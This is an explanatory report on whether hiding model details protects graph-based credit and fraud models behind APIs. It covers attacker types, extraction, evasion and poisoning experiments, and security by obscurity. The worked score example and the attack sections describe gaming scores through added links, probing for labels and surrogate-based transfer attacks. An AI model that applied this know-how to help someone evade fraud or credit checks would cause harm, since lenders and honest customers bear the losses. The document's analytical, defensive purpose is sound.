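# Does hiding model details protect graph-based credit and fraud models served through APIs?

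## How graph-based credit and fraud models work, and what an API hides

A graph-based risk model scores a person, account or transaction using its own data and the data of whatever it is linked to, such as the people it exchanges money with, the companies that guarantee its loans or the other accounts that log in from the same phone. Lenders use these models to estimate who will default, and payment firms and online shops use them to find fraud. Many newer models are graph neural networks (GNNs), which compute a node's score by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours.

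Firms run these models on their own servers. Other software uses them through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and answers that hides the model's design and parameters. Some of this secrecy is ordinary commercial caution. A firm that also relies on it to stop people from gaming the score is practising security through obscurity, which means protecting a system by keeping attackers ignorant of how it works. How well this works depends on what an attacker would need to know, which in turn depends on how the models turn links into scores.

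### Nodes, links and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, and each firm decides what counts as either. *NetDP* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a graph built for Ant Credit Pay, the consumer credit service in the Alipay payment app. Its nodes are users, and its links are friendships, money transfers and purchases, with weak or irrelevant links removed. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph for Weixin Pay, Tencent's payment service, with two kinds of node, users and risk events. A link connects a user to an event the user triggers, such as a suspicious cash-out. For company loans, *A Review on Graph Neural Network Methods in Financial Applications* (2021) describes graphs that link companies when one guarantees the other's debt. In online retail,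 *Graph Neural Networks in Real-Time Fraud Detection with Lambda Architecture* (2021) connects orders through shipping addresses and device identifiers.

Links are worth modelling because risky users tend to be linked to each other. Lin and colleagues found that Ant's users with five or more defaulting neighbours had a default risk almost 800% higher than users with none. This tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class is called homophily. Links are also available when other data are scarce. People who had joined Alipay within the past month had little credit history but, on average, more than 40 neighbours. For these new users, a model built on the graph alone performed better than Ant's conventional credit model, but the conventional model performed better for everyone else.

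The calculation that carries information along the links is called message passing. Lin and colleagues use a simple version:

$$h_i^{(k)} = \sigma\left( W \cdot \frac{1}{|N_i|} \sum_{j \in N_i} h_j^{(k-1)} \right)$$

Here $h_i^{(k)}$ is a list of numbers that describes user $i$ after $k$ rounds, and $N_i$ is the set of that user's neighbours. In each round, the model averages the neighbours' lists from the round before, multiplies the result by $W$, a table of parameters learned in training, and passes it through a fixed curve $\sigma$ that keeps the numbers in range. After the last round, a final set of weights turns the list into the predicted probability of default, a number between 0 and 1. Each round extends the reach by one link, so after two rounds a user's score also depends on the neighbours of neighbours. Most GNNs also feed in the node's own features at every round, as in the general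 formula in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018).

### Models in use

Companies have described several live systems in papers, using their own production data as evidence. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (2020) reports that Alipay's GNN catches tens of thousands of malicious accounts a day, mainly by finding accounts that share devices and are active in the same bursts. *GraphFAS* (2026) describes a system, in production for more than two years, that searches transaction graphs for useful signals. Experts check these signals before other risk models use them. *Grad* (2025) explains that WeChat Pay first applies blacklists and fixed fraud rules, blocking any user who matches either. The graph model then examines the remaining users.

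Liu and colleagues give the fullest account, using the KS statistic, which is the widest gap between the cumulative score distributions of risky and normal users, on a scale of 0 to 100. In offline tests, their model scored 53.0 and a standard model without a graph scored 48.1. They then ran their model on half of the traffic for 30 days and compared it with two models already in service. It scored 63.2 overall, compared with 62.1 and 62.9 for the other two. It was slightly behind the better one on active users (55.1 against 55.6) and clearly ahead of both on inactive users (28.4 against 25.6 and 24.3). *Linking Bank Clients using Graph Neural Networks Powered by Rich Transactional Data* (2020) found that adding a standard GNN raised the Gini index, another measure of ranking quality, by only 0.8%.

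These gains in accuracy are modest, but a model's score for one applicant can depend heavily on that applicant's links even if using links only slightly improves how the model ranks the whole population.

### A worked score

For example, a hypothetical lender gives every customer a value between 0 and 1, with higher values for safer customers. It scores an applicant by averaging the applicant's own value with the mean value of their neighbours in the graph, and approves anyone who scores 0.40 or above.

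An applicant has a value of 0.30 and three neighbours with values of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The neighbours' mean is 0.30, so the score is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, and the lender refuses the application. The applicant then forms links to two customers with values of 0.90. The mean of the five neighbours is now 0.54, so the score rises to 0.15 + 0.27 = 0.42, and the lender approves the application, although the applicant's finances haven't changed.

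The applicant needed to know that links to safe customers raise a score, but not the formula, the weights or the cut-off. Without those details, the applicant could not be sure how many links to add. One new link would have given a score of 0.375 and led to a second refusal. If the lender had put only a quarter of the weight on neighbours, the applicant would have needed six such links instead of two. Hiding the parameters therefore did hinder the applicant, who might have added more links than necessary or had more applications refused. How much this matters depends on how hard a link is to get and how often a person can apply.

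Credit has been the standard example of this weakness for years. Dai and colleagues imagined a criminal who connects to respectable people on Facebook or LinkedIn, and Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, imagined fraudsters who fake connections with high-credit customers. Both examples are hypothetical, and the tactic would be harder to use on real graphs. Ant's filter would discard a link that looked too weak. In Weixin Pay's graph, a new friend creates no link because links run from users to risk events, so a user who wanted a better score would have to avoid triggering those events. Even without seeing the parameters, though, a user could easily guess that a suspicious cash-out counts against them.

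### Three ways of serving a score

The same model can be deployed with very different levels of outside access. A lender's internal decision service has no outside callers. The lender's own application or payment system sends a customer identifier and the details of the request, and the service looks up everything else. Liu and colleagues report that at Weixin Pay, one process fetches the user's trade history, WeChat usage and social interactions while another runs the graph model, and the system merges the two into a risk score and a ranking. These go to other risk-control modules, which act immediately against high-confidence cases and put medium-risk users on a watchlist. Users never receive the score, though they can see when they have been blocked, and those on the watchlist may see nothing.

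The need to respond quickly limits what such a service can take into account. At eBay, Zhang, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) designed *BRIGHT*, a system that computes numerical descriptions of accounts and other entities in batches and scores only the transaction itself in real time. A new link between two older accounts would presumably not affect scores until the next batch.

When a vendor provides the score, the client, usually a lender, sends details that identify a person or company and gets back a number, sometimes with a risk band or reason codes, which it feeds into its own rules. *DefaultGNN* (2026), a model that predicts company defaults from who buys from whom, comes close to this arrangement. Its developers tested it with Techfin Ratings, a licensed credit rating agency, by combining the graph score and the agency's existing score in a separate, simpler model and simulating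 an approval threshold. For corporate firms, the approval rate rose from 51.57% to 58.52%, with the default rate among approved firms unchanged at 0.41%. For sole proprietors, the approval rate rose from 36.13% to 47.24%, and the default rate fell from 0.14% to 0.11%. In such a set-up, the client sees the graph score itself for every applicant it asks about, while the applicant gets a decision that also depends on other information.

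The third way to reach a model is through a general cloud endpoint, where a firm runs the model on a cloud provider's machines and the endpoint answers any request with valid credentials. *Reforge* (2025), a paper on serving GNNs quickly, cites an Amazon guide to building a real-time fraud detector this way with Amazon's model-hosting service, its graph database and an open-source GNN library. The firm chooses the format, so the caller may send only a node's identifier, which the endpoint looks up in a graph database, or may send the node's features and links. The endpoint commonly returns a probability for each class. An endpoint that accepts links from the caller is the most exposed of these arrangements, because the caller can invent a neighbourhood and see its score without opening an account or moving any money.

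### Six things that can be secret

Calling a model secret can mean hiding any or all of at least six facts, and one can leak while the rest stay secret. The table lists each fact with the matching part of the worked score and with what Liu and colleagues published about Weixin Pay.

| Possible secret | In the worked score | What Liu and colleagues published |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Own value plus neighbours' mean | Two graph layers, 64 numbers per node, four attention heads, a three-month history window |
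| Parameters | The two weights of one half | Training settings, such as a learning rate of 0.001, which yield the weights only to someone with the data |
| Input features | Each customer's value | Broad categories: trade history, WeChat usage, social interactions |
| The graph | Who has links to whom | Types of node and link, and the size: about 498 million users and over 60 types of risk event |
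| Training labels | Past repayments, had the lender trained its formula | The labelling rule (fraud on record at a given date, or within the next 90 days) and the share of users without a label, 88.3% |
| Decision threshold | 0.40 | Two levels of response, without the cut-offs |

Weixin Pay's architecture is published in conference proceedings. A competitor that keeps its own two-layer GNN secret gets little protection from doing so, because others can guess that design. At any lender, the graph and the features are only partly secret, because every applicant knows some of their own features and links. A lender can keep its cut-off unpublished indefinitely, but each approval or refusal narrows the range of possible values.

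### Access levels and attack types

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker sees only what it returns. Papers define "grey-box" differently. The grey-box attacker of Jin and colleagues lacks the parameters but has the training labels. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for an attacker who has neither the architecture nor the parameters.

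Jin and colleagues give their black-box attacker every node's features and the complete list of links, but no model parameters or labels. This matters to a lender because hardly any loan applicant has that much information. Readers who take "black-box" to mean an outsider with only API access will therefore overestimate the threat from some published attacks, and they need to check whether the attacker in each experiment has the graph.

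The answers also differ in how much they reveal. A hard label gives only the decision, while a soft label also gives a score or probabilities. Dai and colleagues rank an attacker with soft labels above one with hard labels, and they rank lowest an attacker who can query some cases but must attack others. The invented lender shows why soft labels help an attacker more. Suppose someone has guessed the form of its formula and knows the applicant's own value (0.30) and the neighbours' mean (0.54), but not the weights. A single soft label of 0.42 reveals the weights, since only an even split produces that score. The hard label "approved" shows only that the own value carries no more than about 58% of the weight, and only to someone who knows the cut-off. A real GNN has far too many parameters to work out from one answer.

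An evasion attack changes inputs or links at scoring time so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. The applicant with two new links did this. A poisoning attack happens earlier and corrupts the data the model learns from. The same links can do both in a live service that retrains on later outcomes, as Weixin Pay does, because links made to evade today's model can end up in the training data for the next. A graph injection attack adds new accounts and links without altering existing ones, which suits a fraudster who can open accounts but can't change other people's. Injection can be used for evasion or poisoning, and the injection attack listed in Jin and colleagues' overview is a poisoning attack.

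Model extraction instead aims to copy the deployed model, called the victim model. The attacker sends it queries and trains a surrogate model on its answers. The query budget is the number of answers the attacker can obtain. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the surrogate and the victim give the same answer. It differs from accuracy because a faithful copy repeats the victim's mistakes.

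An attacker can also use a surrogate for a transfer attack, designing changes on the surrogate and then using them on the victim model. Jin and colleagues describe grey-box attackers who train the surrogate on labelled data instead of obtaining it through extraction. Secrecy then protects the victim only to the extent that the two models react differently to the same change. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute, has a separate heading for the transferability of attacks under evasion.

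### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers' long-standing rule against relying on secrecy goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*, which set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs was referring to the secrecy of the tables, code books and machines, not of the key, which the third requirement says the correspondents must be able to change at will. He reasoned that once many people hold the equipment, any engagement involving one of them can expose it, even if nobody commits treason.

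Petitcolas (2023) argues in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. A risk model's secrets are hard to replace because none is quite like a key. A lender cannot replace the graph. It can move its threshold quickly, but doing so changes whom it lends to. It can also retrain the model to get new parameters, but in the worked score the direction of the neighbours' effect, which is the useful fact, stays the same for any positive weight.

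A common argument for secrecy is that it can still make attacks harder when it is one of several defences. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that hiding how a system works can help protect it, and objects mainly to relying on obscurity as the main protection. The applicant who did not know whether two links or six would be enough is an example of how hiding details can help. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes the principle that security should not depend on obscurity, because a defender who must withstand unhindered probing is at a disadvantage. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) uses game theory to argue the opposite, that hiding is generally worse for security than inviting widespread scrutiny. That conclusion applies to a lender only if capable outsiders would study a published model and report its faults, which is far from certain for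 a credit score.

Law professor Peter Swire proposed a test that is easier to apply, which *Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), discusses. Under this test, secrecy helps little when an attacker can easily probe a system to learn how it works, and makes more sense when probing is impossible, difficult or pointless. The same secrecy therefore protects a GNN less behind a cloud endpoint than behind an internal decision service. If the endpoint accepts invented neighbourhoods and returns probabilities, an attacker can probe it with almost no effort. Probing the internal service requires submitting an application in somebody's name each time, and the attacker gets back only a yes or a no.

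## Identifying the attackers and what each can already see

How easily someone can probe a risk model also depends on who they are. A lender that buys scores from a vendor may collect thousands of them in a day and hold data that a loan applicant could only guess at, so how well secrecy protects the model has to be judged separately for each kind of attacker.

Four kinds of attacker cover most cases. A single applicant wants one loan or payment approved. A fraud ring controls many accounts and can coordinate them. A client firm has credentials for a vendor's API, and the attacker may be the firm itself, hoping to copy the model, or somebody who has stolen its credentials. An insider or supplier works on the model, the data or the machines that run them. The table shows what each attacker can usually see of the six possible secrets, though access varies between firms.

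| Secret | Single applicant | Fraud ring with many accounts | Client firm with API credentials | Insider or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Lacks it; can guess from published papers | Lacks it; can guess from published papers | Lacks it; vendor documents narrow the guess | Often knows it, or can ask a colleague |
| Parameters | Lacks them; one decision reveals almost nothing | Lacks them; can learn by trial what gets through | Lacks them; can train a surrogate on the answers | Can copy them if access controls allow |
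| Input features | Knows own details, but not what the firm calculates from them | Knows its own accounts' details and can compare how they fare | Knows the fields it sends, but not those the vendor adds | Knows the list and may see the values |
| The graph | Knows some of their own links | Knows the links among its accounts and can make more | May know its own customers' links, but not the rest | May see part or all of it |
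| Training labels | Knows own repayment record | Knows which of its frauds went unnoticed | Knows how its own customers repaid | May see part or all of them |
| Decision threshold | Lacks it; one decision gives a rough hint | Lacks it; many decisions narrow it down | Usually sets its own | Can often look it up |

A fraud ring initially knows little more about the model than an applicant does, but it can collect more answers from the model and create links between its own accounts. Those links can also hurt the ring, because once the firm catches one account, a model that relies on homophily will rate the others as riskier.

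Insiders have the most access, but they also have the least need to fool the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, rate white-box attacks as impractical against the average company because someone who knows that much about the model usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, altering a patient's record takes less effort than altering a scan so that a model misreads it. The equivalent at a lender would be an employee who edits an applicant's file or approves the loan by hand. Raff and colleagues expect white-box attacks mainly after a data breach, when outsiders gain access that only insiders had. Their ratings rest on their own judgement, not on counts of attacks.

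### What leaks without an attack

Companies voluntarily disclose a good deal about their models, as Weixin Pay's engineers did. Dai and colleagues, some of whom worked at Ant Financial, the company behind Alipay, wrote in 2018 that GNNs can learn to give users higher ratings for having high-credit connections. They were describing GNNs in general, not a particular Ant product, but that was all the applicant in the worked score needed to know. They also listed behaviour that would look suspicious in a friendship network, such as adding many friends quickly or befriending someone with no friends in common.

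Vendors also discuss their defences in public. *We Need Defensive AI to Protect Us From AI Attacks*, a post by the US credit-scoring company FICO, proposes that a model should return false scores to anyone who seems to be studying it. The model might score a prober's test purchases of between $300 and $500 as unusually safe, and the bank would then watch for real transactions in that range. The post is not evidence that FICO does this. Publishing the idea probably does little to weaken the defence, since a prober who has read the post still can't tell which scores are false and now has a reason to doubt them all.

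Other documents reveal model details because their purpose requires it. A patent has to describe an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. A vendor's documentation has to list the fields a client must send and the range of scores returned. Competitors can infer roughly what a firm has built from a job advertisement that lists experience with a particular graph database and GNN library. Such documents mostly reveal the architecture and the broad categories of features. They rarely contain parameters and never contain the graph.

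Even a firm that publishes nothing about its model will probably use a design that others can guess. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) used six models to represent the field, three general-purpose GNNs and three built for fraud detection, and an attacker could try all six.

In *FRAUD-RLA*, a study of attacks on card-fraud detection, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) assume that fraudsters may know how a system builds its features but not its current weights, which change over time. They accept that a skilled attacker could in principle obtain any information, for instance by tricking an employee, but doubt that anyone could do so often enough to threaten the whole system. That reasoning suits card fraud, where each theft is small, but is weaker for large business loans, where a single success could pay for months of preparation.

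Every approval or refusal also reveals a hard label from the model, and the lender can't withhold it from the applicant. A fraud ring can pool the outcomes from all its accounts. So can a loan broker, who legitimately sees one lender's decisions on hundreds of customers, often along with their full applications. Where the law requires lenders to explain refusals, the reasons they give reveal more about the model.

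### Why a loan applicant is not a laboratory attacker

In most published attacks on GNNs, the attacker has a graph or at least submits parts of one. A loan applicant does neither, because the lender builds the graph from its own records and the application form has no field for listing neighbours in the graph. To change the graph, the applicant has to do something the lender will record as a link, such as sending money to someone, and wait for it to appear in the lender's data.

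Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues have a useful way to describe this position, although they had card payments in mind and not graphs. They split the features of a transaction into three parts:

$$x = \langle x_c, x_k, x_u \rangle$$

Here $x_c$ stands for what the attacker controls, such as the amount, $x_k$ for what the attacker knows but can't change, such as the card's brand, and $x_u$ for what the attacker doesn't know, such as the earlier transactions on a stolen card. A graph makes $x_u$ much larger. An applicant knows some of their neighbours but not the values the lender has assigned to them, and has never met most of the neighbours' neighbours, who may also affect the score. A real applicant, unlike the one in the worked score, would have to guess which customers are safe.

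A refusal is also hard to interpret. In the system Lunghi and colleagues model, a transaction goes through only if the hand-written rules and the trained classifier both accept it. A fraudster whose payment fails can't tell whether the rules or the classifier rejected it, so the refusal isn't a reliable label for training a copy of the classifier.

Querying a model is riskier for a fraudster or a loan applicant than for an attacker in an image-recognition experiment, who can test thousands of altered pictures and submit only the one that works. As Lunghi and colleagues point out, a fraudster's every test is also an attack, and a failed one may lose them the card. A loan applicant has to put an identity on each attempt, and the lender keeps a record of it. Research rarely takes these risks into account. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022)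 reviewed the 88 adversarial machine-learning papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found only three that gave any cost in money. The others typically counted queries, which treats them all as equivalent.

Studies of GNN theft have assumed even stronger attackers. Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026), in *Dagger*, report that earlier work allowed attackers full probabilities, large query budgets, access to the whole graph and advance knowledge of the victim's design. They also found that the published code for several attacks gave the attacker the whole graph even though the papers claimed tighter limits. Their own attacker gets only hard labels, doesn't know the design and can submit only small subgraphs drawn from 5% of the nodes in the victim's training graph.

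This fairly describes a client with access to a cloud endpoint that accepts links, but not an applicant. The experiments used citation, co-purchase and co-author graphs. The largest had 34,493 nodes, so 5% of it was about 1,700 nodes. The same share of Weixin Pay's 498 million users would be about 25 million people. An attacker might need a much smaller share of a bigger graph, but even a thousandth of that number, about 25,000 people, is more than most fraud rings could manage.

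Choi and colleagues study a case closer to finance. One of their three main test graphs came from an insurance company and has 122,792 medical claims, 1,264 of them fraudulent. Their simulated gang adds new claims and links so that the insurer's model will pass the gang's existing fraudulent claims. It plans these additions using the insurer's original graph, some of the fraud labels and a surrogate model. A real gang would know its own claims and perhaps those of a complicit doctor, but not the other hundred thousand or so. The experiment therefore applies to a gang that has a source inside the insurer or has bought a leaked copy of the data.

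In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues discuss the same mismatch in AI generally. They note that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

A study can reasonably assume that an attacker has more access than real attackers do. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Sony, assumes that the attacker has the training data, because each layer of a system should be secure even if another fails. This is Kerckhoffs's reasoning, and it makes sense for deciding how strong a model should be, but it is a poor guide to how often attacks will happen. A lender that treats a 90% success rate in such a study as a forecast for its own applicants will spend its money in the wrong place.

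### How fraudsters probe live systems

There is little evidence on what attackers do, but it suggests that they use simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples (inputs that an algorithm has altered to fool a model) or the gradient calculations that researchers use to make them. They then obtained data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of those pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old evasion tricks.

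In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get past a black-box phishing detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on what they already knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to finish and the winning team was the last, so the attack that used the fewest queries may have taken the most work.

None of this evidence comes from finance. It also misses successful evasions, because those go unnoticed and an incident database can only list what somebody noticed. The authors acknowledge this limit in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still relies on their finding and adds no new evidence.

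In payments, the best-known form of trial and error is card testing, in which criminals make small purchases to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Anyone who does this at scale will also notice which kinds of purchase get refused. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, one of whom works at the payment processor Worldline, describe a version aimed at the model itself in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023). A fraudster with many compromised cards runs varied transactions, loses some of the cards and learns from the others which transactions the system classifies as genuine. They present this as something fraudsters could attempt and give no actual case. They also note that the system keeps adapting as customers' habits change, so what the fraudster learns goes out of date.

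Some evidence suggests that most card thieves don't study the detector first. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues cite earlier research in which fraudsters' first purchase on a newly stolen card seemed unrelated to how the owner had been using it. A thief who had studied the detector would presumably have tried to match the owner's habits. Losses are still large. The 2023 paper puts worldwide losses from payment fraud at $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020. Some of that fraud may have involved studying models, but much of it evidently didn't require it.

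Fraudsters can also change who they appear to be. A synthetic identity combines real and invented personal details into a customer who doesn't exist. A mule account belongs to a real person who passes on stolen money for someone else, knowingly or not. The two are likely to fare differently against a graph-based model, because a synthetic customer starts with few links, or with links to other synthetic customers, while a mule may have years of ordinary payments to family, shops and an employer. Whoever controls the mule account takes over those links, which an outsider couldn't easily fake. Hiding the model's parameters doesn't prevent this, because almost any model would score the account as normal until its behaviour changes.

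The closest thing to a documented model-based attack on a working fraud system is a test by Cartella and colleagues. They trained a surrogate model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted these to an unnamed live system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six (13.6%) without human review. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. As far as the paper reveals, the system used tables of transaction data, not a graph. Hiding the architecture wasn't enough to stop the attack, because the attack didn't depend on knowing it. However, the attack did rely on training data that an ordinary fraudster would have struggled to get.

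### Copies of production models

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone extracting a production credit or fraud model, graph-based or not. The nearest cases come from other fields. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from the ATLAS catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In one, the attackers read the metadata that Proofpoint's spam filter added to emails and used it to build a copycat model, which helped them get past the filter. A lender could make a similar mistake by sending its app the exact score along with the decision, even if the app didn't display the score.

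Researchers also copied a machine-translation service by sending it sentences and training a model on the translations. Raff and colleagues give this result little weight because the copy covered only one pair of languages, and a rival would have to repeat the work more than 5,000 times to match the whole product. They argue that stealing a model seldom makes commercial sense because the copy is no better than the original and always lags behind it. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty as low to moderate where there are no safeguards such as access controls or query limits. These views are compatible because stealing a model can be easy but not worthwhile. Access controls would do little against a client firm, which already has valid credentials.

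The commercial argument is less convincing for credit than for translation in one respect. A rival can collect sentences from the internet but can't easily collect ten years of other lenders' repayment records, and a surrogate trained on a vendor's scores would capture some of what the model learned from those records. But if the model is graph-based and the vendor looks up the links itself, a surrogate is of little use without the vendor's graph, and the thief would have to make do with the data it can send or already holds. Such a surrogate might be too weak to sell but still good enough for planning an evasion attack.

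The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring. A client that pays for every query and spreads them over a year looks much like any other client, and the vendor may never find out what it did with the answers. Firms that do find out have reasons to keep quiet. Even in an experiment with no criminal involved, Cartella and colleagues withheld every detail of the system they tested, citing the economic danger of revealing its weaknesses.

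## Testing how much damage an attacker can do without knowing the model

With so few confirmed attacks to study, the best evidence on what secrecy achieves comes from experiments. The most direct kind runs the same attack several times against one model and gives the attacker less information each time. The amount by which the damage falls is the protection that secrecy provided:

$$\text{protection from secrecy} = D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{limited}}$$

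$D_{\text{full}}$ is the damage an attacker can do knowing the whole model, and $D_{\text{limited}}$ is the damage an attacker can do knowing less. Suppose an attacker who knows a lender's model can get 30 of 100 bad applications approved, and one who doesn't can get 24 approved. Keeping the model secret prevents six of those 30 approvals, and guarding it better won't prevent the other 24.

The subtraction is fair only if both attackers may make the same changes to the same cases and each uses the best method available at their level of knowledge. If the fully informed attacker uses a weak method, $D_{\text{full}}$ comes out too small and secrecy looks worthless, or even harmful. It also helps to include an attacker who makes random changes, because hiding the model can't prevent damage that requires no knowledge of it.

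Few studies meet all these conditions. Most also vary only what the attacker knows about the model and let every attacker see the whole graph, so they measure the value of hiding the architecture and parameters but not of hiding who is linked to whom.

### Deleting one link from a transaction graph

Dai and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a payment system, using one day of transactions from an e-commerce business. Their graph had 2.38 million nodes (buyers, sellers and credit cards) and 8.1 million links. They attacked a graph convolutional network (GCN) whose task was to tell abnormal transactions from normal ones. A GCN is a plain, widely used GNN that takes a weighted average over each node and its neighbours. For each test case, the attacker could delete one link within two steps of the target.

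The attacker with full access calculated gradients, which estimate how much the model's error would grow if a link became slightly weaker, and deleted the link with the largest effect. The attacker with soft labels used a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 candidate changes, keeps the most damaging, and combines and alters them over 10 rounds. The attacker with hard labels trained a separate program by trial and error, giving it a reward of 1 when a deletion caused a wrong decision and −1 when it didn't. Dai and colleagues also tried every permitted deletion, which shows the most damage any attacker could do under these rules. The last column of the table converts their percentages into numbers of cases.

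| What the attacker used | Accuracy on 812 test cases | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.67% | 0 |
| Random deletion | 87.44% | 10 |
| Gradients (white-box) | 86.33% | 19 |
| Soft labels | 85.96% | 22 |
| Hard labels | 85.43% | about 26 |
| Every permitted deletion | 85.22% | 28 |

The white-box attacker did less damage than the attacker who saw only decisions. It chose deletions using gradients, which describe the effect of a tiny change to a link, and removing the link completely can have a different effect. An attacker with the model could instead have tried every deletion on a private copy, so the right figure for full knowledge is 28 errors, not 19. By that measure, hiding everything except the decisions prevented about two errors in 812 cases.

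An attacker can also try every deletion without knowing the model, as long as each attempt gets an answer. On this test, hiding the parameters therefore doesn't protect against an attacker with unlimited free queries, and the only obstacle is the number of queries needed. The genetic algorithm could use up to 1,000 for a single case. A cloud endpoint that accepts links might allow that, but a loan applicant could never submit so many applications.

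In a further test, the program that had learned from the first 812 cases chose deletions for 800 new ones without querying the model about them. Accuracy fell from 91.88% to 89.10%. It fell to 88.88% when the researchers tried every deletion and to 90.75% when they deleted at random. The program therefore caused about 22 of the 24 possible errors, while random deletion caused nine. A fraud ring would be in a similar position if it had learned from old accounts and then opened new ones. However, on three citation graphs, in which the nodes are academic papers and the links are references, the same approach caused only 55% to 68% of the possible damage. The much higher share on the transaction graph may be partly luck, since it is based on only 24 cases.

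These figures are also weaker evidence about fraud than they first appear. Accuracy counts a wrongly flagged honest transaction and a missed fraud as the same error, so the results don't show how many frauds got through. The attacker could see the graph and delete other people's links, whereas a fraudster can avoid using a particular card but can't erase a stranger's purchase from a company's records. Even the best possible attack changed the outcome in only about 3% of cases, so most of the model's resistance to losing one link came from the model and the data, and would have remained if the firm had published everything.

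Dai and colleagues also tried a simple defence. They retrained the model while dropping links at random at each training step, so that it would depend less on any one link. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, going from 88.67% to 88.55%. Errors caused by the gradient attack fell from 19 to 10, about the same as for random deletion, but errors caused by the attacker with hard labels fell only from about 26 to 22. A firm that tested the defence only against the gradient attack would conclude that it had halved the damage, even though an attacker with less information could still cause most of the errors it caused before.

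### Hiding the architecture from a fraud gang

Choi and colleagues instead tested the effect of hiding the model's architecture. They compared the damage their simulated gang did when its surrogate shared the victim's architecture and when it was a plain GCN. The matching surrogate started training from different random values, so its parameters differed from the victim's. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the architecture, since in both cases the parameters were hidden and the graph was visible.

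Besides the insurance claims, the experiments used 45,900 Yelp reviews, some of them fake, and 16,488 news articles that the same people had shared on Twitter. The attack targeted three detectors designed for heterophilic graphs, where fraudsters link themselves to honest nodes. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN use only the neighbours that seem similar to the node they are scoring. GAGA groups neighbours by their known labels and treats newly added nodes as unlabelled. The table gives the share of the gang's fraudulent nodes that each detector missed before the attack, and the rise in percentage points after it.

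| Data | Detector | Missed before the attack | Rise, same architecture | Rise, plain GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | CARE-GNN | 16.4% | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| Insurance claims | PC-GNN | 16.2% | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Insurance claims | GAGA | 15.7% | 19.4 | 11.6 |
| Yelp reviews | CARE-GNN | 29.8% | 2.1 | 25.8 |
| Yelp reviews | PC-GNN | 59.1% | 10.8 | 35.1 |
| Yelp reviews | GAGA | 28.0% | 9.7 | 1.6 |
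| News articles | CARE-GNN | 48.0% | 42.1 | 40.4 |
| News articles | PC-GNN | 55.6% | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| News articles | GAGA | 21.7% | 25.3 | 19.7 |

On the insurance data, the only financial data of the three, hiding the architecture reduced the damage by about eight percentage points for CARE-GNN and for GAGA, and by about one for PC-GNN. The CARE-GNN result is the least certain, because the rise with a matching surrogate had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across the five runs. On the news data, hiding the architecture made little difference except for GAGA.

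On Yelp, surprisingly, the attacker with the wrong architecture did far more damage to CARE-GNN and PC-GNN than the attacker with the right one. This is probably because the attack improves its plan by following the surrogate's gradients, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN keep some neighbours and discard others, and such all-or-nothing choices tend to produce poor gradients. A GCN has no such step, so it may be easier to learn from. A gang that knew it was facing CARE-GNN could still practise on a GCN, so the larger of the two rises should count as the full-knowledge result. By that measure, hiding the architecture did not reduce the damage in those two cases.

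On the insurance data too, the protection from secrecy depends on the attack method. Against the newer method, secrecy kept the share of frauds that GAGA missed eight points lower. With an older method, TDGIA, that share rose by 1.2 points when the surrogate matched GAGA and by 7.7 when it was a GCN, the opposite of the pattern in the table.

An attacker who can't build a competitive fraud model may still be able to plan an evasion attack, because the surrogate doesn't need to be good at catching fraud. On the Yelp data, the plain GCN had an AUC of 0.58, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random fraud above a random honest case and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attacks planned on this GCN still worked against two much better detectors.

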